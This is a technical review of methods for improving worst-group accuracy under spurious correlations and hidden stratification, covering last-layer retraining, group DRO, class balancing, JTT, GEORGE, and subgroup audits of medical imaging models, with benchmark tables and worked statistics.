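| Dataset | ERM | Balanced subset | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 89.1 | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 85.6 | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 68.9 | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
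| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | – | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

DFR is within two points of group DRO on three datasets and three points behind on MultiNLI. On the first three, the group DRO figures come from Sagawa and colleagues' earlier work, so this is not a side-by-side test. DFR needs far fewer group labels, because group DRO requires one for every training example. The Waterbirds comparison still favours DFR in one respect, because DFR fits its last layer to the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, while group DRO trains on only 56.

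### Held-out data and balanced data

The second stage should use examples the network has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data gave significantly worse results. An overparameterised network has usually memorised its minority training examples, so the existing weights can fit those examples well even when they work poorly on new ones.

Held-out data may not be enough on their own. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, and called this a free lunch. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that neural collapse was the cause, but found no strong evidence of collapse on four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. In neural collapse,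 the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Features of held-out examples would stay spread out, so a last layer fitted to them might have a better boundary.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the size of each fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM model on the held-out examples. On Waterbirds, they therefore compared ERM on all the data with ERM on 80% of it followed by retraining the last layer on the other 20%. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it reduced worst-group accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced. A last layer retrained at a given ratio did about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments.

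Hidden differences in balancing explain the free lunch. In the 2023 experiments on Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the class-balancing method weakened the ERM models used for comparison.

### Balancing the training data

A developer with group labels can also balance the data and then train with ordinary ERM. Idrissi and colleagues argued that this approach rivals group DRO. In their results, training on balanced subsets came within 2.3 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and 3.3 on CelebA, but fell 8.8 points behind on MultiNLI. The smallest MultiNLI group has 1,521 training pairs, so a subset with six equal groups keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Some of the shortfall may come from discarding more than 95% of the data.

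Idrissi and colleagues also balanced the classes alone, which requires no group labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, object that the good results of class-balanced sampling depended on extensive tuning with group labels. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with standard settings until training loss was very low, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. They compared three ways of balancing classes:

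- upsampling, which draws every class equally often;
- upweighting, which multiplies the loss on the rarer class; and
- subsetting, which discards examples from the larger class.

With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the small group inside the rare class. On CelebA, that group is blond men, and upsampling shows the network each of them several times as often as it otherwise would. Stopping training early at the right moment seemed to prevent the collapse, but choosing that moment normally requires validation data with group labels.

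Subsetting avoids this repetition, but whether it helps depends on which class contains the small groups. On CelebA, the discarded images all show people who aren't blond, so the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, reducing the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls. A mixed method, which discards part of the larger class and then samples both classes equally, beat all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but subsetting remained better on CelebA.

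Much of the damage from poor class balancing seems to be in the last layer. Hill and colleagues found that upweighting gave very poor worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but that the model matched the best class-balanced ERM after its last layer was retrained on class-balanced held-out data. The features it had learnt must therefore have remained useful despite the poor accuracy.

Equal group sizes are not always the best target either. Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fall as the groups approached equal size. Pan and colleagues found many near-optimal mixes in their Gaussian model. They also trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four real or partly synthetic datasets. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one on the average of the group accuracies, and some beat it.

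They use the slope of accuracy in their model to decide which groups to enlarge. On one unbalanced version of Waterbirds, repeating rare examples until all groups were equal in size changed worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 36.6%. Repeating them to move towards the mix chosen using the slope raised it to 54.1%. They also report a gain from discarding examples, but the baseline for that comparison can't be right, because its worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than its average over the groups (77.7%).

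Pan and colleagues also replaced the balanced set in DFR with an unbalanced one of the same size. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about as high, so a developer with few minority examples may not need to cut every group down to the size of the smallest.

### What retraining leaves behind

A model with good worst-group accuracy may still rely on the spurious attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

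| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues track malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group under ERM, whose accuracy rose by 21 points after retraining. But benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points, to 77.7%. A clinic would also have to deal with many more false alarms.

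The ERM column shows that pasting a patch into malignant images did not change accuracy. It should have lowered accuracy if the network had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Only 12% of the training images show malignant lesions, and this imbalance may explain more of the original failure than the patches do. After DFR, accuracy on malignant lesions is 13 points higher with a patch than without, possibly because the last layer learnt to recognise pasted patches. In the balanced set, every patch in a malignant image was pasted.

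Le and colleagues base their own objection on maps of the image regions that activate each feature. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the features it removed responded mainly to patches or image borders. But some that it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight of such a feature as a whole.

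A linear layer can sometimes cancel the spurious part of a mixed feature by subtracting another feature that responds only to the patch, so a mixed feature alone doesn't show that patches affect the model's output. Maps of the whole model's output did still show some influence from patches in selected images. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that their results on skin images may not apply to other data.

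An ImageNet experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is a clearer case where retraining the last layer isn't enough. When an object has the shape of one class and the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with last-layer retraining and to 60.3% with full training.

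### Eight examples per group

Many of these results depend on hundreds of labelled minority examples. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares the methods using far fewer. For most of its tests, the researchers built datasets of 1,000 images in which each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct it.

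One of the methods they tested, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits each image just enough to change the model's prediction. A teacher checks whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. Many of these images fall into the minority groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the versions with two minority groups, and for Follicles, a medical dataset the researchers left in its natural proportions.

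| Task (spurious attribute) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling or not (watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Blond or not (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour tint) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Follicle stage (follicle size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

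Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the study's nine datasets. This reverses the order on Waterbirds, but DFR had no held-out data in this study. To give every method the same images, the researchers adjusted the last layer on a balanced part of the training set, usually 32 images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. On Follicles, where DFR did best, the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

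The other methods also differed from normal use. Group DRO started from the trained ERM model instead of training from scratch. Counterfactual distillation used a network trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert, so it used information that the others did not. With only two validation images from a minority group, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so any choice of settings based on it is unreliable.

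### What the group DRO objective adds

If group DRO improved the features, its models should keep an advantage over ERM models when the last layer of each is retrained in the same way. In follow-up work that Kirichenko and colleagues summarise, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that ERM features are highly competitive with group DRO features. After retraining on balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.1% for ERM and 89.9% for group DRO with early stopping. On CelebA the figures were 89.4% and 91.1%, and on MultiNLI 72.6% and 73.3%. Group DRO therefore seems to work mostly by changing how the network uses its features, which a developer can do after ERM training with much less computation.

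The same experiments confirm how much group DRO depends on early stopping. On Waterbirds, before the last layer was retrained, group DRO reached 90.7% with early stopping but 68.5% without it, about the same as ERM at 68.9%.

Training on balanced subsets gives a rough estimate of how much group labels help without the worst-group objective. Based on the benchmark table, whose figures come from different papers, it achieves about 86% of group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Differences in tuning could explain the remaining gap of two or three points. On MultiNLI, balanced subsets achieve only about a quarter of the gain, while DFR achieves three quarters. The remaining three-point gap between DFR and group DRO is the best evidence for adaptive weights in these comparisons.

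Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that developers who already have a labelled validation set use it to train part of the model as well as to choose settings. Class balancing and counterfactual distillation don't need group labels during training. But without group labels, a developer can't tell whether discarding data to balance the classes will help, as it does on CelebA, or remove the examples that matter, as it does on Waterbirds.

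## Finding and protecting groups that nobody has labelled

A developer without group labels can try to infer them and then train as if the inferred labels were real. One strategy is to cluster the features of a trained model, hoping that neglected subclasses form separate clusters. The other is to treat the examples that a model gets wrong early in training as the minority group.

### Clusters in place of group labels

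Sohoni and colleagues call their clustering method GEORGE. It relies on their argument that a model's features must at least partly separate two subclasses if the model is more accurate on one than on the other. The developer

1. trains a network with ERM on the superclass labels,
2. takes the features of the training examples in each superclass and compresses them to a few dimensions,
3. clusters the compressed features separately within each superclass, and
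4. trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The program doesn't use subclass labels at any step. It first chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are, then splits the data more finely to avoid missing small clusters, keeping the extra clusters that don't look spurious. It also assigns each validation example to a cluster and keeps the version of the new network that does best on its worst validation cluster.

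In theory, the program doesn't have to decide which subclass each example belongs to. If it knows the distribution of each subclass c within superclass S(c), it can weight each example's loss by

$$w(x,c) = \frac{p(x \mid z=c)}{p(x \mid y=S(c))}$$

and average over the superclass, which gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on subclass c. Sohoni and colleagues prove that if every subclass is Gaussian in a known feature space, training on these estimates approaches the best worst-subclass loss as fast as training with true labels, up to logarithmic factors. In practice nobody knows that feature space, and the network's own features stand in for it.

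On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-subclass accuracy from 63.3% under ERM to 76.2%. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true subclass labels. The third task was to separate handwritten digits below five from the rest, with 95% of the eights removed. Worst-subclass accuracy was 93.9% under ERM, 95.7% with GEORGE and 96.8% with true labels. GEORGE lowered average accuracy by less than two points on all three datasets.

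### What the clusters contain

The researchers compared the clusters with the known subclasses. Precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. In every run, the clustering reached at least the precision and recall shown, except for the eights, where it did so in 80% of runs.

| Subclass | Share of its superclass | Precision | Recall |
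|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Digit eight | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Blond men, ERM features | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, pretrained features | 6% | 93% | 68% |

A cluster with 19% precision and 91% recall would hold about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 217 waterbirds on water. Four fifths of the images in the average loss that group DRO minimises are therefore the easy ones, on water. Group DRO still helps, because waterbirds on land are about four times as common in the cluster as among waterbirds generally, but the easy images limit how much.

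The last two rows suggest that impure clusters were the main problem on CelebA. When the researchers clustered features from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large dataset, worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3%, close to the result with true labels. But the BiT features did worse than the ERM features on the other datasets, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between them.

The make-up of the validation data also matters. By default, the researchers weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the rare groups' shares of the training set. Without this weighting, birds on land made up half of the validation waterbirds, and GEORGE's worst-subclass accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%. Choosing the network by its true worst-subclass accuracy on validation data gave only slightly more, 83.8%. So GEORGE can work without subclass labels when choosing a network, provided that the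 validation set contains enough of the rare cases.

A developer can also use the clusters only to evaluate an existing model. The ERM model's accuracy on its worst Waterbirds cluster was 76.8%, compared with 97.3% overall and 63.3% on the true worst subclass. On CelebA the corresponding figures were 56.7%, 95.7% and 40.3%. The clusters revealed both failures but understated them, as one would expect when easy examples make up most of a cluster.

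### Skin lesions with coloured patches

GEORGE's most useful result in medical data came from this first, diagnostic stage. On the ISIC photographs of skin lesions, where only benign lesions have coloured patches, an ERM model had an overall AUC of 0.957. The AUC was 0.922 on images without a patch and 0.875 on those that also needed histopathology (a biopsy examined under a microscope).

The patches inflate the overall AUC because a model can almost perfectly separate the benign images that have them from the malignant images. If half of the benign images have a patch and every comparison uses the same malignant images, the AUC for the patch images must be about 0.99 for the two halves to average 0.957.

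The program was given no labels for patches or biopsies. Its clusters still separated images with and without a patch almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, it also produced a cluster in which at least 77% of the images had needed histopathology, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a clinic choosing one threshold from the overall curve would miss more cancers than it intended among the lesions that need a biopsy.

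Finding the subclass did not help improve performance on it. The AUC for the histopathology cases was 0.876 with GEORGE and 0.875 with group DRO on the true subclasses, while the overall AUC fell to 0.927 and 0.933 respectively. These cases seem inherently hard, since doctors couldn't diagnose them by eye either.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes instead of its features. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

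1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of passes T through the data, and collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set E.
2. Train a second model from the beginning with ERM on a dataset that contains each member of E λ times and every other example once.

The second stage therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta;(x,y)) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

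The first model's training has to stop early, before the model fits every training example and leaves E empty. If it stops too soon, E contains errors of every kind. On Waterbirds, training for T = 40 to 60 passes worked well, and worst-group accuracy was lower outside that range.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with average accuracy in brackets. Learning from Failure is an earlier method that trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favours easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples that the first fits poorly.

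| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 75.9 (96.0) | 78.0 (91.2) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 64.4 (82.5) | 77.2 (85.1) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 68.0 (82.0) | 70.2 (80.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 60.5 (92.5) | 58.8 (92.5) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

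JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, with results from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks because, as Liu and colleagues note, balancing the two labels alone does about as well there as group DRO.

The error set identifies the minority only roughly. On Waterbirds it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. Another 27% were landbirds on water, and more than half were waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. The first model probably misclassifies waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class.

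When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so these examples were useful even though they seemed out of place. When the researchers instead replaced every example in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The number of examples from each group therefore matters much more than which examples they are. JTT behaves like reweighting by group and class, with weights that come from the first model's mistakes.

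Unlike JTT, CVaR DRO picks a new set of high-loss examples to emphasise at every step. During training on Waterbirds, the share of these examples that were waterbirds on land varied between about 1% and 10%, and at times the set included only a fifth of that group. To test whether this instability does harm, Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every ten passes, 72.1% with one every 20, and 88.6% with one every 50. Frequent updates lose most of JTT's benefit, but occasional ones seem harmless, at least on this dataset.

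Other methods combine the two strategies. SPARE clusters the outputs of a briefly trained network within each class, then samples the clusters more evenly. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) searches for the division of the data on which a trained model's loss is most sensitive to a small rescaling of its outputs, then applies group DRO to the resulting groups. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) needs some group labels, because it trains a network on group-labelled validation data to predict the group of each training example.

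### Spurious attributes that the network learns late

A model's early mistakes reveal the minority only if the model learns the spurious attribute well before the core feature, as it does in Waterbirds and CelebA. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SpuCoSun dataset to test what happens when the spurious attribute takes longer to learn.

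The model classifies scenes into four types, such as recreational or residential. An image generator added an object to each scene, and in 98.5% of the training images the object matches the type of scene. In the fast version, recreational scenes nearly always contain a golf ball. In the slow version, the object can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. The model takes longer to learn these varied objects, but it still learns them before the scenes. There are 16 groups, one for each combination of scene and object type. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

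| Method | Group labels for training | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 21.9 (3.5) | 29.3 (1.4) |
| JTT | No | 63.5 (0.3) | 55.8 (1.1) |
| SPARE | No | 66.3 (1.6) | 62.2 (1.4) |
| EIIL | No | 64.4 (3.2) | 65.9 (1.3) |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7 (1.8) | 65.5 (2.3) |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 64.4 (1.5) | 69.9 (0.6) |

JTT lost almost eight points in the slow version and SPARE lost four, although ERM did better there. With a slower attribute, the network relies partly on the scene early in training, so its outputs separate minority from majority less cleanly. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the inference methods assigned more minority examples to the majority in this case.

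They conclude that group inference generally struggles with slow attributes, but their figures don't support this for EIIL, which matched group DRO in both versions. EIIL searches for a division of the data that reveals the groups, instead of reading them directly from early errors or outputs. In the slow version, though, it scored four points below equal sampling with true group labels.

### The labels used to choose a model

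All of the JTT results above depend on group labels. Liu and colleagues used none in training, but they chose T, λ and the regularisation strength by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
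|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

On Waterbirds, ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, ten points higher than JTT tuned for average accuracy. Using group labels for tuning mattered more in this comparison than the choice of method. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour weak regularisation and long training, the conditions under which reweighting loses its effect.

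A small number of labels can be enough. Labelling a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, but labelling a twentieth gave only 76.0%. A twentieth contains about seven waterbirds on land, so measured accuracy on that group can change only in steps of 14 points. On CelebA a twentieth was enough, although that is 993 images. Labelling any number of images requires knowing which groups to label, and in hidden stratification those groups are unknown.

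Tuning also takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy achieved with the best settings. They estimate that choosing settings takes about 100 times as much computation for group inference methods as for others, because each candidate setting requires inferring groups and then training another model on them. Checking the inferred groups directly against labelled validation data predicted the final accuracy well and would avoid most of this computation, but it uses the same validation labels.

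### Choosing by the worst class

Yang and colleagues tested how well algorithms perform when there are no group labels at all. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained with the best combination three more times. They ran the comparison with attribute labels available for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither. When there were no attribute labels, methods that need groups used the classes instead.

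Their simplest finding is about when to stop training. On six datasets, they compared several stopping rules that use no group labels with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below the best possible. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, left it only 1.8 points below. On CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points.

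When each group lies within one class, a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed worst-class accuracy. The rule therefore rejects models that neglect a whole class, which overall accuracy can miss when that class is rare. But it can't detect a failure hidden inside a class. On the CelebA test set, a model that missed every blond man and made no other mistakes would have a worst-class accuracy of 93%. The rule did worst on CelebA, at 5.0 points below the best choice.

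The next table shows worst-group accuracy when no group labels are available, for ERM and for the best of the 16 other methods reported in this setting. Choosing the best of 16 after seeing the test results somewhat exaggerates the improvement over ERM on every dataset.

| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 75.8 |
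| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 74.1 |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 50.1 | 61.8 |
| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.2 | 68.6 |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 66.8 |
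| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| NICO++ | Both imbalances, attribute generalisation | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalisation | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalisation | 27.7 | 33.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with attribute imbalance or attribute generalisation. No method made a real difference on MultiNLI or MIMIC-CXR, which test attribute imbalance. The results on attribute generalisation are more mixed, because two methods that retrain the last layer gained three to five points on Living17.

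Class imbalance may explain more of the success than spurious correlation does. All four gains of more than ten points come from datasets with class imbalance, while the gain on MetaShift, which has only a spurious correlation, was three points. This pattern is expected because methods without group labels can balance only the classes.

The methods designed to find minority groups did poorly. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 60.1% for JTT and 52.9% for Learning from Failure, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 64.3% for sampling the classes equally. On CelebA, JTT scored 48.3%, nine points below ERM. Retraining the last layer gave the highest averages, about 66%. One version reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, possibly helped by that dataset's unusually balanced validation set.

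### Discovered subgroups as an audit

Developers can also search for subgroups just to check a finished model. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) combines the model's predictions with features from a separate pretrained network. Those features can capture visible properties, such as a tube or the angle of an X-ray, that the tested model's own features have lost.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a simplified version to medical images. Domino originally used the true labels as well, and they left these out so that a hospital could apply the method to new, undiagnosed patients. Their program fits a mixture of subgroups S_j to the features z_i and predictions ŷ_i of all images by maximising

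$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

A larger γ gives the predictions more weight in forming subgroups. The researchers raised γ until the subgroups began to resemble recorded attributes less, and settled on 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions.

In the first test, two artificial marks were added to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, each correlated with the diagnosis. Without labels for the marks, the program found subgroups corresponding to their combinations, and the model's accuracy on these subgroups matched its accuracy on the true ones. In unaltered skin images, the program found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model's accuracy was 5%.

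*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), the larger follow-up, examines a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The dataset has unusually detailed records. Accuracy ranged from about 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 subgroups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race, projection and other diagnoses. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 discovered subgroups, and the researchers conclude that discovery reveals larger gaps than the records do.

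Much of that difference comes from how the program forms its subgroups. In the subgroup with an accuracy of 0.61, the model had flagged nearly every image, so sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02. When a model flags everybody in a group, its accuracy equals the share who have the condition, and about 61% of these patients had an enlarged heart. The program had mostly grouped together images to which the model gave high scores. The other two discovered subgroups with accuracy below 0.80 were also distinguished by positive predictions. All the rest had an accuracy of 0.83 or higher, no worse than the recorded subgroups.

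The 5% result on skin lesions probably has the same explanation. To be right on only 5% of those 738 lesions, the model must have flagged at least 684 of the 721 benign ones. When cancer is very rare in a dataset, most of the lesions any model flags will be benign.

A person could not tell who belongs to such a subgroup without seeing the model's answers. The subgroup can still be useful, because a hospital can identify its members before anyone knows the diagnosis and send them to a specialist, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest. Other subgroups are easier to interpret. In one that contained many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

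The choice of pretrained network changes what the audit finds. None of the 15 subgroups was associated with lung disease when the network had been trained on general photographs, but four were when it had been trained on biomedical images and text. The range of accuracies was similar in both cases. A developer who runs the search once therefore sees only one of several possible ways to divide the patients.

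### When the records are missing

A hospital may know which attributes matter but not have them on file. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that predicts these attributes from the image. CAPRA trains a separate predictor for each attribute, such as age band, camera or image quality, and uses a small set of patients with complete records to correct the predicted probabilities. It never evaluates a correction on the patients used to fit it. A developer can then calculate the model's error for each predicted attribute, or pass the predicted groups to a training method.

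Li and colleagues tested the second use with five training methods on retinal photographs, images of skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, including from 60.3% to 73.2% with JTT on retinal photographs. It fell only with last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, from 77.7% to 74.5%, and balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) also fell there, by 8.5 points. The largest gains came where the original method was very weak, so they are weaker evidence that the predicted groups helped.

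Unlike many of Domino's groups, CAPRA's have names that a doctor can check. However, CAPRA can only examine attributes that somebody has listed beforehand. It also ignores categories with too few members to measure reliably, so it could miss a rare subclass.

### Telling a real subgroup from noise

A search for weak subgroups will always find a weakest one, even when the groups differ only by chance. If a model is 90% accurate on every kind of image, and a program randomly divides the test set into 100 groups of 50, the worst group will usually have an accuracy of about 78%. On new images, the same group's accuracy would be about 90%.

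The obvious protection is to find the subgroups on one set of data and measure them on another. Bissoto and colleagues fitted their subgroups on 22,263 validation images, then assigned 22,281 test images to them and reported only the test results. The two sets should share no patients, because a pattern peculiar to one patient could otherwise appear in both and seem confirmed.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the test data measure a subgroup. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples and extreme percentages, is

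$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the skin-lesion subgroup, 5% of 738 is about 37 correct answers, so p̂ is 0.0501. The numerator is 0.0527 ± 0.0160 and the denominator is 1.0052, which gives an interval from 3.7% to 6.8%. Chance can't explain an accuracy that low.

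The same subgroup is far too small to measure how many cancers the model finds. If the model had caught 15 of the 17 malignant lesions, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 66% to 97%. Both calculations treat the images as independent, so they understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient.

Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of false alarms. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The Bonferroni correction, which Bissoto and colleagues use, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 15 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0033, and confidence intervals meant to hold for all the subgroups at once become about one and a half times as wide. After correction, 11 of the 15 discovered subgroups and eight of the 17 recorded ones differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining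 patients. Only the subgroup of flagged images differed significantly in AUC.

Reported improvements on a subgroup need the same scrutiny as reported gaps. One discovered subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers, so the researchers retrained the model with group DRO, using membership of that subgroup as the group label. Balanced accuracy on images with a pacemaker rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But the pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images, so sampling error has a standard deviation of about three points, and a rise of this size doesn't establish that the retraining helped.

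## The trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy

Methods that protect the worst group often lower average accuracy. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 percentage points below ERM's on Waterbirds and 2.0 points below on CelebA. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the model with the best average has to give up accuracy on some group. The rest may result from how the model is trained, and a better method could recover it.

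### A forced conflict

Suppose that half of the birds in a dataset are waterbirds and a classifier receives two binary cues. The background matches the label 95% of the time. The core feature, say the apparent shape of the bill, matches the label 90% of the time. The two cues err independently given the label. The groups are the four combinations of label and background, and the two in which the background conflicts with the label together make up 5% of the data.

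| Rule | Background agrees (95% of data) | Background conflicts (5% of data) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Follow the core feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Combining the background and the core feature doesn't raise the average further. When the two cues disagree, which happens on 14% of the photographs, the background is right about twice as often as the core feature (9.5% of all photographs against 4.5%). The rule with the best average therefore always follows the background. No rule can exceed 90% accuracy in the worst group, so the inherent hardness of the task is 10%.

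A classifier could also compromise, following the core feature with probability p when the cues disagree. Its accuracies would be

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{agree}} = 1 - 0.1p, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{conflict}} = 0.9p, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = 0.95 - 0.05p$$

Worst-group accuracy rises by 18 points for each point of average accuracy lost. In a set of 1,000 photographs, switching entirely from the background to the core feature corrects 45 of the 50 minority photographs and adds 95 errors among the other 950.

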